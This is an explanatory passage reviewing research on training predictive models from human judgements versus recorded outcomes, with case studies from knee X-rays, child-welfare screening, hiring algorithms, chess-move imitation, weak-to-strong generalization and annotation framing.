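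### Radiologists' grades and patients' pain

In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) argues that medical models should learn from nature rather than from humans, because a model trained on doctors' labels automates their judgement. A study of knee X-rays shows how much the choice of labels can matter when the images stay the same.

Osteoarthritis wears away the cartilage in a joint. Radiologists usually grade its severity in the knee from 0 to 4 on a scale that Kellgren and Lawrence published in 1957, after studying white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade. The additional pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the scale may miss physical damage that is more common in Black patients.

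Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a neural network to predict from a patient's X-ray how much pain the patient had reported. Black patients reported worse pain on average than other patients. This gap was 9% smaller among patients with the same radiologist's grade, and 43% smaller among patients with the same prediction from the network. The results were similar for patients with low incomes and for those with less education.

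A network trained on the radiologists' grades would have had little chance of finding this, because every radiologist used the same scale. If the scale leaves out a painful kind of damage, averaging the grades doesn't correct the omission.

The 43% may reflect the network's ability to recognise race rather than damage that radiologists overlook. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that neural networks can identify a patient's race from X-rays, although radiologists cannot. A network that only recognised race and predicted the average pain for each group would account for the whole racial gap without finding any damage. How well the network predicts pain among patients of the same race is therefore a stricter test of what it has learned.

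Reported pain is also the right target for only some purposes. A surgeon deciding whom to offer a knee replacement wants to know who is in pain and whether the operation would relieve it. The network was not trained to predict that relief, and the radiologists' grades were not designed to predict it either.

### Learning from staff only where they agree

In the heart and knee studies, relying less on professionals' judgements revealed things the professionals had missed. But outcome data can also omit things that professionals notice. At the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff choose which calls to screen in for investigation, the county's model predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years. But a child can be in danger without being removed. If an investigator arranges help for the family and it works, the records contain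 no removal, and a model trained on removals learns to rate similar calls as low-risk.

In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga and colleagues try to get the best of both targets. They train a model on the staff's decisions where staff agree with one another, and on outcomes everywhere else. The difficulty is that only one person screens each call, so nobody can see directly whether a colleague would have made the same decision. The method estimates this in four steps:

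1. Train a model to predict the staff's decisions, and pick out the calls for which it is nearly certain of the answer.
2. For each of these calls, estimate how much every past decision contributed to the prediction. A formula called an influence function does this by approximating how the prediction would change if one training example counted for slightly more.
3. Add up these contributions for each member of staff. Treat the staff as agreeing if the prediction draws on many people's decisions and those people mostly push it in the same direction.
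4. Build a new set of labels, with the staff's decision for calls on which they agree and the recorded outcome for the others. Train the final model on these labels.

The third step matters because the first model can predict a decision with confidence when it has learned only one person's habit. This would happen if the same person handled almost every night-time call about a teenager and screened them all out.

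Suppose staff screen in 97 of 100 calls about injured infants, and courts later remove 15 of the children. A model trained on removals gives these calls a risk of about 15%, while the combined labels mark nearly all of them as needing investigation. For calls about missed school, staff might screen in 55 out of 100 and disagree about which ones. The combined labels for these calls are then based on what happened to the children whose cases staff investigated, rather than on the staff's screening decisions.

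In Allegheny County's records, De-Arteaga and colleagues found high-risk calls that staff recognised but that the county's training target did not fully capture. Their method improved precision for these calls, meaning that a larger share of the calls it flagged deserved attention. The journal version, published in *Management Science* in 2025, adds simulations of a clinical setting. In both settings, labels that combined outcomes with staff decisions gave better predictions than either alone. The simulations are the cleaner test because the researchers could define the correct answer, whereas nobody has a complete record of which children in the county were really in danger.

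De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when all the experts share a bias, and none of its four steps can be used to check whether the experts' consensus is correct. At the hospital, doctors' decisions showed no sign of using the more complex information about heart risk. If they consistently declined to test a certain kind of high-risk patient, the method would replace those patients' outcomes with the doctors' decisions, discarding the evidence that could have revealed the error. Staff may also agree because they have all seen the same computer-generated score, as hotline staff in Allegheny County have since 2016.

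The records are often not enough to tell which kind of agreement it is. Suppose staff screen in only 50 of 1,000 calls from anonymous neighbours, and courts remove the child in 15 of those 50 cases. If those 15 were the only dangerous cases among the 1,000, the true rate of danger is 1.5%, and staff are right to screen out most such calls. If staff picked the 50 more or less at random, the rate is about 30%, and they are missing hundreds of children in danger. Using the combined labels means assuming that the staff are right. The county could check this by investigating a random sample of the calls that staff agree to screen out.

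## Hiring: field experiments and simulations with past applicants

Employers could reduce the problem of selective labels by interviewing some of the applicants they would normally reject. Few employers do this on purpose, but it happens by accident when recruiters are inconsistent. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) sets out a theory of when an algorithm can learn from these accidental interviews, and reports a field experiment with a hiring algorithm at a large company.

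### Accidents as experiments

In Cowgill's model, a recruiter has to choose one of two applicants to interview. A type 1 applicant passes the interview with probability *p*₁, and a type 0 applicant with the lower probability *p*₀. The recruiter earns a reward *r* if the applicant passes, but also gets a private satisfaction *b* from choosing type 0. This is the bias, which may be a group prejudice or a preference for something else, such as a famous university. A random influence *η*, such as the weather or a football result, makes type 1 slightly more or less appealing on each occasion. It averages zero and has no connection with how good the applicants are. The recruiter interviews the type 1 applicant if

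*r*·*p*₁ + *η* > *r*·*p*₀ + *b*

Cowgill considers recruiters who choose the better applicant no more than half the time.

A developer then trains a model on the company's records, which show each applicant's type and whether they received an offer. Applicants who never had an interview count as failures. The model therefore learns that type 1 applicants succeed with probability *q*·*p*₁ and type 0 applicants with probability (1 − *q*)·*p*₀, and it chooses type 1 only if

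*q*·*p*₁ > (1 − *q*)·*p*₀

Suppose *p*₁ is 60% and *p*₀ is 20%, and the recruiter chooses from 100 pairs of applicants, with one of each type in every pair.

| How often the recruiter picks type 1 (*q*) | Offers to type 1 | Offers to type 0 | Total offers | Type the model picks | Offers from the next 100 pairs if the model picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 20 | Type 0 | 20 |
| 15% | 9 | 17 | 26 | Type 0 | 20 |
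| 30% | 18 | 14 | 32 | Type 1 | 60 |

If the recruiter's choices contain no noise, the model reproduces the bias unchanged. With a little noise, the model does worse than the recruiter, because it stops choosing type 1 applicants by accident but hasn't learned to prefer them. Once the recruiter picks type 1 more than 25% of the time, the model reverses the bias. This threshold depends on how much better the type 1 applicants are. It would be about 8% if *p*₀ were 5%, and 45% if *p*₀ were 50%. So a few accidental choices are enough to correct a bias against much better applicants, but a bias against slightly better ones persists unless the recruiter chooses almost at random. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, an earlier version of the theory, Cowgill (2019) calls these accidental choices "inadvertent A/B tests", after the trials in which companies show different customers different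 versions of a web page.

The noise in the recruiter's choices helps only because someone recorded their outcomes. A model trained on the recruiter's decisions would always pick type 0, because the recruiter picked type 0 in 70 of 100 pairs, and the number of offers would fall from 32 to 20.

The 25% threshold exists because the developer counts rejected applicants as failures. If the records also showed who had an interview, the model could compare pass rates among only those people. Even in the 15% case, its data would show that nine of 15 interviewed type 1 applicants had passed. The comparison works because *η* is pure noise. If the recruiter had useful private information, it could produce the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described.

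Biased interviewers can also make the model choose the wrong type. If they unfairly fail one in four of the type 1 applicants who should pass, the 18 offers in the 30% case fall to 13.5, and the model goes back to picking type 0. If they fail more than two thirds of them, the model picks type 0 even when the recruiter chooses completely at random.

Developers may not notice any of this, because they usually judge a model by how well it fits past records. In Cowgill's theory, the fit is best when recruiters are consistently biased, which is also when the model can improve least on their decisions. Experienced recruiters may also produce worse training data than novices if experience makes them more consistent but no less biased.

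### An algorithm that overruled the screeners

Cowgill's experiment took place at a company hiring software engineers in one location. The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years. As in the theory, an offer counted as success and anything else as failure. The cues were education, work history, skills and the words on the résumé, such as "served" or "directed". The company generally left out names and demographic data.

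Over about a year, the algorithm scored some 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company chose half of these 800 at random to be invited straight to an interview, and sent the other half to the human screeners as usual. The screeners accepted about 50% of the applicants they saw. About 80% of those invited automatically had an interview, and the rest had already withdrawn. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

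Comparing the two halves shows how well applicants did when the algorithm chose them but the screeners would not have. Each half had 400 people, and the automatic half had about 120 more interviews and about 44 more offers. The pass rate for the additional interviews was therefore 37%.

These applicants were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than applicants both the algorithm and the screeners chose. Cowgill also reports that they were 18% more likely to accept an offer, apparently compared with the same group, but the results section gives a difference of about 15% from the control group's average. Once hired, they added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day than engineers the screeners had picked from the same pool.

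In the first comparison, applicants whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose should have been stronger than those whom only the algorithm chose, because they had passed two selections. They did worse, so the screeners' choices among these 800 people seem to have done more harm than good. The experiment provides much less evidence about the other 39,000 applicants, because the algorithm was never allowed to reject anyone the screeners wanted. The draft also leaves blank the comparison between the algorithm's picks and people whom only the screeners chose. The evidence for adding the algorithm's choices to the screeners' is therefore stronger than the evidence for replacing the screeners.

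The people who gained were mostly unconventional applicants, including women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious universities, and people with no referral or previous experience. Interviewers rated the algorithm's picks higher for leadership and cultural fit, and about the same for general aptitude.

An algorithm can help such applicants even while it counts their background against them. If it takes off 5 points for inexperience and the screeners take off 10, inexperienced applicants are better off with the algorithm. Cowgill found that the algorithm's weights often pointed in the opposite direction from its effect on a group, so someone who inspected only the weights could be wrong about whether it helped that group.

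### How far the result goes

Cowgill attributes the gains to applicants whom screeners had treated inconsistently in the past, as the theory predicts, but the 2020 draft's section on the role of noise has a heading and no text. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm improved on the screeners in this group, but it does not establish why. Cowgill also reports that a simple weighted sum of a few résumé facts could recover 70% to 90% of the benefit. Psychologists found something similar when they replaced experts with formulas, and the result suggests that much of the gain came from weighting familiar facts better. Both explanations can be true, since the company could only learn better weights from applicants it had interviewed.

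The training target is also a human judgement, because the company's own employees conducted the interviews. If these interviewers shared a prejudice with the screeners, the algorithm would have learned it, and its picks would still have passed the interviews. The number of lines of code is less open to this objection, but it covers only the people hired, and by the draft's figures the algorithm led to about 40 additional hires.

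The company's hiring policy may also have helped. It made an offer to anyone who met its standard, so an additional hire didn't take a place from someone else. An employer with five vacancies would need to know whether the algorithm's picks were better than the people they displaced. In 2025 Cowgill still listed the study as a working paper.

The screeners do not appear to have had useful private information. In the automatic half, they learned of the algorithm's choice and then rated each applicant from 1 to 5. Their ratings predicted who would pass, but no longer did so once Cowgill controlled for the algorithm's score. The screeners agreed with the algorithm on 85% of applicants who had not withdrawn, compared with 60% when they did not know its choice. Such deference helps when the algorithm is right, but in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened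 résumés with help from a racially biased model.

### Exploring on purpose

Learning from recruiters' accidents is inefficient, as Cowgill acknowledges, and the accidents stop once a consistent algorithm takes over. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) designed an algorithm to seek out unfamiliar applicants. They compared it with an ordinary one using 88,666 past applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters had rejected 95% of applicants without an interview, and only 10% of those interviewed were hired.

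Both algorithms began with the same model, trained on applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017. It predicted whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. Li and colleagues did not count rejected applicants as failures, because that would have confused the recruiters' decisions with the applicants' quality. They then ran both algorithms on the applications from January 2018 to April 2019, updating them after every 100 applicants.

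The ordinary algorithm used supervised learning and picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. This favours people who resemble past successes, a tendency critics often illustrate with an Amazon recruiting tool that penalised the word "women's". The exploring algorithm ranked applicants by

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

where the uncertainty is larger for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the training data. Statisticians call this an upper confidence bound, because it is roughly the highest chance that the data make plausible.

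Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20% with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points, and another has a predicted chance of 15% with an uncertainty of 6 points. The ordinary algorithm ranks the first applicant higher. The exploring algorithm gives them scores of about 24% and 27%, so it ranks the second higher. If the company interviews several people like the second applicant and hires none of them, both the prediction and the uncertainty for such applicants fall, and the algorithm stops selecting them.

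The table compares the people whom each method would have interviewed. About 13% of all applicants were Black or Hispanic.

| | Recruiters | Ordinary algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Would get and accept an offer | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both algorithms chose applicants with much better prospects than those the recruiters chose, but they had opposite effects on the share of Black and Hispanic applicants selected. When Li and colleagues withheld race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm, its Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. They also required the ordinary algorithm to match the make-up of the applicant pool, which lowered its estimated hiring rate to about 10%. Because only a few of every 100 applicants were interviewed, the quota made it choose about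 one Black or Hispanic applicant in each round, whether or not that round had any strong ones.

### Estimating how rejected applicants would have done

The hiring rates for the two algorithms are estimates, because many of the applicants they chose were never interviewed. Li and colleagues calculated the rates by giving more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled people the recruiters usually rejected. If similar applicants had a 5% chance of an interview, each one who was interviewed counts as 20. This method works only if the recruiters had no useful information that the algorithms lacked. That assumption is more plausible here than in a courtroom, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little more than the standard online form that supplied the algorithms' data.

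Li and colleagues also tested the assumption that recruiters cannot spot good applicants in ways the data do not show. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had this ability, the applicants whom strict recruiters let through should have done better in their interviews than those whom lenient recruiters let through, but they did not. Among applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to get the job.

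Another comparison used only applicants who had been interviewed, so that every result was known. To score the recruiters' preferences, Li and colleagues trained a model to predict whom the recruiters would interview, a method called judgmental bootstrapping. The model predicted the recruiters' choices fairly well, but the applicants it ranked highest were, if anything, slightly less likely to get the job. When this model and the ordinary algorithm ranked applicants differently, the company had hired between 5% and 8% of those the model ranked higher and between 17% and 20% of those the algorithm ranked higher.

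This comparison alone could be unfair to the recruiters, who may have been good at rejecting hopeless applicants and poor only at ranking the rest. The results for strict and lenient recruiters make that less likely. At this company, the recruiters' shared preferences seem to have had little to do with who would succeed, so making their decisions more consistent would not have helped much.

The recorded outcome still depends on the company's own opinion of an applicant and the applicant's decision to accept. Only 296 people in the training data had job performance ratings, too few to train a model on. Among employees with such data, those who scored higher on the model of the recruiters tended to have slightly worse ratings and fewer promotions, while those who scored higher on the algorithms tended to have better ratings.

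It is also unclear why the ordinary algorithm chose so few Black and Hispanic applicants. Rambachan and Roth's theory predicts that a model trained only on interviewed people will favour a group for which recruiters set a higher bar, but this algorithm did not favour Black and Hispanic applicants. The recruiters may have lacked the private information that the predicted effect depends on, they may not have set a higher bar, or the interviewers may have been biased.

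The real data did not show that the exploring algorithm learned faster. It could update only on applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed, and over the 16 months its hiring rate was not clearly different from the ordinary algorithm's. The benefit of learning appeared only in simulations, where the exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner when Li and colleagues artificially raised the success rate of Black applicants during 2018. The real data therefore show that exploration can bring in more Black and Hispanic applicants with little or no drop in hiring rates, but they do not yet show that the benefit of learning outweighs any such drop.

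### Interviews scored by AI

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, looked at what applicants were doing a year later, an outcome that did not depend on the interviewing company. In 2024 they advertised three technology jobs in the United States. Many applicants were invited to record answers to five standard questions, with no interviewer present. A commercial AI tool and one of four professional recruiters then independently scored each of 1,019 of these interviews, using the same criteria.

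The AI tool is a decision-trained model. Its developer collected more than 125,000 interviews, had two or three trained experts rate each one, and fitted a model to predict the ratings from the transcript. The tool did not use the applicants' appearance, voices or résumés.

Avery and colleagues found LinkedIn profiles for about 80% of the applicants. The table shows how much more likely each outcome was for an applicant whose score was one standard deviation higher.

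| Outcome about 12 months later | AI score | Recruiter's score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 points | +3.9 points |
| In work, if unemployed when applying | +7.9 points | +1.2 points |
| Senior job title | +6.1 points | −1.2 points |

The AI score predicted all three outcomes better than the recruiter's score did, but neither was a strong predictor. The AI score explained 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role, and the recruiter's score explained 0.6%. In a regression that included both scores, the difference between them for this outcome was just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold. The AI's figure for new jobs is 9.5 points in the paper's text but 7.2 in its table.

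Part of the AI's advantage may come from averaging, because each recruiter's score is one person's opinion, while the tool was trained on the ratings of many experts. On 100 interviews that all four recruiters scored, their ratings had a correlation of 0.66. If that is typical of any two recruiters, averaging the scores of a very large number of them would raise the recruiters' 3.9 points to about 4.8, still less than the tool's 7.2. The rest of the difference could be chance, or the experts, who held regular discussions to keep their ratings consistent, may have used better rules than these four recruiters. The study did not test those experts, so it does not show whether the tool is better than the people who trained it.

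Avery and colleagues identify some habits that may have made the recruiters less accurate. The recruiters' scores for later answers correlated above 0.80 with their score for the first, compared with about 0.5 for the AI, and added almost nothing to their predictions. This suggests that they formed an impression early and kept it. Their scores also changed over the working day and predicted new jobs less well towards the end of it. Most of this drift would average out in a model trained on many raters. A habit of judging everyone by the first answer might not average out, but the AI scores each answer separately.

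Later employment is also an imperfect measure of quality. Someone who stays in a good job counts as less successful than someone who leaves a bad one, and a senior title may reflect a career that was well under way before the interview. The measure also depends on the judgements of the other employers who hired these people, some of whom may have used the same tool. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the platform that supplies the tool, so a high score could predict a new job partly because the score helps people get one.

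The AI gave women and members of under-represented minorities higher scores than the recruiters did. Men made up 59% of the people interviewed, 63% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42% of the AI's. Under-represented minorities made up 30% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42% of the AI's. These figures do not show which list was fairer, and other AI systems may behave differently. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes leading language models that favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. In an earlier field experiment, reported in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024), evaluators rated women lower than men when they could see applicants' names, but not when they could also see AI scores.

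A company that adopts AI scoring may also lose applicants if it changes the interview to suit the tool. In the 2024 experiment, 68% of applicants invited to a live video interview took part, but only 40% of those asked to record their answers did so. Well-qualified applicants dropped out at similar rates, and women slightly more often than men. Telling applicants that an AI rather than a person would assess them made no clear difference, so the recorded format was the main deterrent. An employer that switched from live to recorded interviews to use the AI's scores might rank applicants more accurately, but it would have about 40% fewer to choose from.

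## Controlled experiments: chess moves and rule-violation labels

In the court, hospital and hiring studies, it was often hard to tell whether a decision was right, because the outcome was missing or was itself somebody's opinion. Chess largely avoids both problems. People have played more than a billion games on the website Lichess, which records every move and the time left on each player's clock. Chess programs called engines play far better than any human, so researchers can use one to score any move, including moves nobody chose. Players' ratings rise when they win and fall when they lose, and the average on Lichess is about 1500. Because both players see the whole board, a model trained on positions has nearly all the information they had.

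### Predicting moves, including mistakes

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) built Maia to predict the move a person would make, whereas most chess programs look for the best move. They trained nine neural networks, one for each narrow band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Each network picks the most likely human move without looking ahead, because looking ahead made its predictions worse. They left out very fast games and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

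A typical position offers more than 30 legal moves. The Maia networks predicted the move the human played between 46% and 53% of the time. Stockfish, a leading engine, matched human moves 33% to 41% of the time, and the best version of another engine, Leela, matched 46%. Each Maia network was most accurate for players near its own rating band, so it had learned what is typical of that level. Weakened versions of Stockfish lost more games but didn't make the mistakes that weaker humans make.

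Later models have improved on this. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compared several on the same 884,049 positions. Accuracy rose from 51.6% for the original Maia to 52.0% for Maia-2, 55.9% for Allie and 57.1% for their own Maia-3. No model is expected to reach 100%, because even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out.

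Bad moves are the hardest to predict. *Maia-2* (2024) attributes this to people trying to avoid them, which makes the ones they still make more random. But some mistakes follow a pattern. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, and trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to make one. Half the moves in the test were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it was also given information such as the players' ratings and remaining time.

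The researchers then took positions that more than ten people had faced and had their networks predict whether over a tenth of those people had blundered. The best network was right 76.9% of the time. This score is probably higher because pooling many players removes much of the noise. The remaining pattern is that certain positions tend to lead people to blunder, and a model can learn this as easily as it learns good moves.

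*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) checked whether Maia had picked up biases that chess writers have described in humans, and found most of the ones it examined. Maia played captures and checks more often than Leela did, and moved less often on the sides of the board. It did not show the human reluctance to move pieces backwards. These comparisons measure only move frequency, so they don't show how many games Maia loses because of these biases. The results fit the theory that copying people preserves their shared habits.

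### Models that play better than their teachers

Maia's developers built it to play like the people it learned from, but it plays better than those people do. The network trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 has a rating of about 1500. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing against it to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

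This result inspired the experiment that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Transcendence*. They trained three transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on Lichess games from 2023. The first learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second from those rated up to 1300 and the third from those rated up to 1500. The training data contained only written records of games, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate each network, the researchers had it play 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of strength. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

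Zhang and colleagues also proved when such a model can beat the best of its teachers. In their theory, *k* experts face the same positions, and each training example comes from one of them at random. A perfectly trained model learns the average of their habits. If it chooses moves at random according to the probabilities it has learned, its expected score is therefore the average of theirs:

*R*(model) = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₖ) / *k*

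where *R*₁ is the first expert's expected score, and so on. An average can't be higher than its highest member, so this model never beats the best expert.

When the temperature is lowered to near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely move, which amounts to a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model with a low enough temperature beats the best expert whenever the moves that win this vote score higher on average than that expert's moves.

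Suppose two players each find the right move in a certain kind of position 40% of the time. When they miss it, one loses her queen and the other loses a rook. In their combined games, the right move is played 40% of the time and each mistake 30%. A model that samples moves in these proportions is right 40% of the time, while a model at near-zero temperature picks the most common move and is always right. A near-zero-temperature model would make the usual mistake every time if it were trained on either player alone, or on both players if they both lost the queen in the same way.

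The results mostly supported the theory. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. A player rated 1450 would be expected to score about 93% against one rated 1000. The two models surpassed the highest-rated players in their training data only at low temperatures. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating at any temperature.

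To see where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to analyse 100 games by the first model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. Much of this came from large gains in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders. The model's moves matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Some of the other 70% were probably nearly as good, but removing the noise from beginners' play did not bring the model to expert level.

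### Why the third model did not improve on its players

Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players make less diverse mistakes. In their view, a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 with noise added, but a player rated 1500 is not like a noisy version of one rated 2000. To support this, they measured how widely players' moves vary in the same position, and found the most variation in the data for the first model and the least in the data for the third.

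This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers could measure variety only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which are mostly openings and endgames. Their measure also counts all moves, good and bad, so players rated 1500 may agree more often because they make the same mistakes or because they make fewer mistakes.

The limit could also lie in the networks. All three ended up at a rating of about 1500, which may be the most a fairly small network can reach without the board position as input. The Maia networks are given the position, and according to Lichess, each plays above the rating band it was trained on, including those trained on players rated well above 1500. Averaging may therefore still help at higher levels. But Maia was also trained only on moves made without time pressure, while its players' ratings include games they lost because they were short of time.

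Critics say the word "transcendence" makes an ordinary effect of averaging sound grander than it is. They are right about the mechanism, because psychologists had been getting similar gains from regression models of experts since the 1960s. Zhang and colleagues call the effect the wisdom of the crowd, and say it gives no evidence of a model finding solutions beyond human experts. Their experiment adds a test of the effect in long games where most positions are new. Possibly no two players in the data ever faced the same position in the middle of a game, so the network has to pool what people did in similar ones.

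### Which mistakes averaging removes

Whether a mistake averages out depends on the model's inputs. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two nearly identical networks on Lichess games, but gave only one information about the clock. They then sampled moves from both networks, at a temperature of 1, in positions where the player had less than 5% of the starting time left.

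| Who chose the move | Share of moves that were blunders |
|---|---|
| The human players | 11.6% |
| Network with the clock | 11.4% |
| Network without the clock | 9.5% |
| Network with the clock, told there was plenty of time | 9.0% |

The network without the clock had learned an average of hurried and unhurried play, so it played better than people who were short of time and slightly worse than people who were not. Adding the clock as an input made it model human play more accurately, which meant playing worse under time pressure. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, also found that information about the clock improved predictions of human moves, by 2.4 percentage points. Likewise, a model of asylum judges can copy the gambler's fallacy only if its inputs include the outcome of the previous case.

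Chess suits averaging unusually well because players can make many different mistakes. In a position with 30 legal moves, two players who both miss the best one will often choose different alternatives. A bail judge has far fewer options, and if the choice is simply to release or detain, any two judges who are wrong about a defendant have made the same mistake.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, followed up the chess study with a simulation in which they controlled the mistakes. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each believed some true things and some false ones, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each got only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. The right answer was still the most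 common one, as with the mislabelled digits in Guan and colleagues' experiment. At a temperature of 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

People who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, but a model can still learn the right answer if the people who know it write about it more. In a second simulation, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

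People who know the right answer may have to write much more than everyone else for it to become the most common answer. If 10 people out of 100 know it and the other 90 share one misconception, each of the 10 has to write about the question more than nine times as often as each of the others. That may happen on the internet, where lawyers write more about law than other people do. It is less likely in the records of a court that assigns cases to whichever judge is on duty, because judges there have to decide the cases they understand badly as well as those they understand well.

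Some developers train a model on its own most common answers. *SIMIT* (2026) proves that when a model does this for a single question, it becomes more accurate only if its most common answer was already right. If the model initially gives the same wrong answer at least 75% of the time, and each of ten rounds of training uses 32 of its answers, that wrong answer has at least a 98% chance of remaining the most common throughout. Training on many questions at once can prevent this, because what the model learns from one question may correct its answer to another.

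### When the model knows more than its teacher

A vote corrects mistakes only if people make different ones. In principle, a model that has already learned a lot from other sources could also correct mistakes that its teachers make consistently. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI, using language models in place of human teachers, to study how humans might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

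The experiment had three steps. The researchers first trained a small "teacher" model on correct answers, and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger "student" model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. They scored the student by the share of the gap it had closed:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (large model trained on correct answers − teacher)

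If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the large model trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. Across 22 language tasks, a model in the GPT-4 family typically recovered this much when it learned from one about as capable as the much older GPT-2. The share of the gap recovered rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded the student for making confident predictions. Results were poor for predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, a task closer to human judgement.

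A student could outdo its only teacher if, for example, the teacher labels every film review containing the word "not" as negative. A student that already understands English will find that the rule "negative reviews are the unhappy ones" fits most of the labels, and may use it to correctly label a review that says "not bad at all" as positive. With more training, it can learn the teacher's actual rule and start making the same mistake.

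Later theory is broadly consistent with this. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites work showing that students improve on their teachers when they cannot fit the teachers' mistakes, and that the more they disagree with their teachers, the more they improve. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations: the student is more capable, the developer discourages it from fitting the labels too closely, or training stops before it has absorbed the errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the teacher must be fairly good, and that its confidence must roughly match how often it is right.

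A large model may have more difficulty surpassing its teacher when the teacher is a person than when it is a small model. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have learned a lot about how people behave, which would make human errors easier to imitate. A small language model's odd mistakes fit no rule that the large model has already learned. But a large model trained on human writing may have learned both the right answer to a question and the answer most people would give. If its training labels contain a common human mistake, the answer most people would give fits those labels better than the right one.

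*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers with systematic biases, such as relying on a cue that happens to correlate with a demographic group. It proposes retraining the student on only the examples the student is most confident about. This should help if the student is unsure in the cases the teacher got wrong, but it would not correct a bias the student had learned with confidence.

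### Describing a case and judging it

A chess engine can be used to check which of two moves is better. Most judgements can't be checked this way, and people's answers can depend on how a developer words the question. Developers often pay people called annotators to label examples for a model. To build a model that enforces a rule against obscene language, they might ask annotators whether a post contains obscene language, and have a computer treat every "yes" as a violation. Annotators might answer differently if asked whether the post breaks the rule, even though the two questions seem equivalent.

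Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that it does not. They made up four rules, each banning three features, and collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule. For each item, 20 online workers who did not know about the rule said whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a worker saw at least one of the features. Another 20 workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then gave their reasons.

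On average, a larger share of workers found a violation when they described features than when they applied the rule. The last column of the table shows the difference.

| Items | Invented rule | One of the banned features | Additional violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of clothing | Dress code for an office or school | High skin exposure | Less than 8 points |
| Photos of meals | School meal policy | High sugar content | 15 to 20 points |
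| Photos of dogs | Pet code for an apartment building | Large size | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments | Guidelines for an online forum | Obscene language | Less than 8 points |

The effect was largest in borderline cases. The two groups of workers gave significantly different answers for 37.8% of all meals, and for 63.3% of meals where at least a fifth of the workers describing features had disagreed with the rest. For comments overall, the figure was only 3.5%.

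Part of the difference may come from the counting method, because a worker who answers three separate questions has three chances to say "yes" by mistake. If the chance is 10% each time, 27% of harmless items will count as violations. But workers who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so the counting method is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

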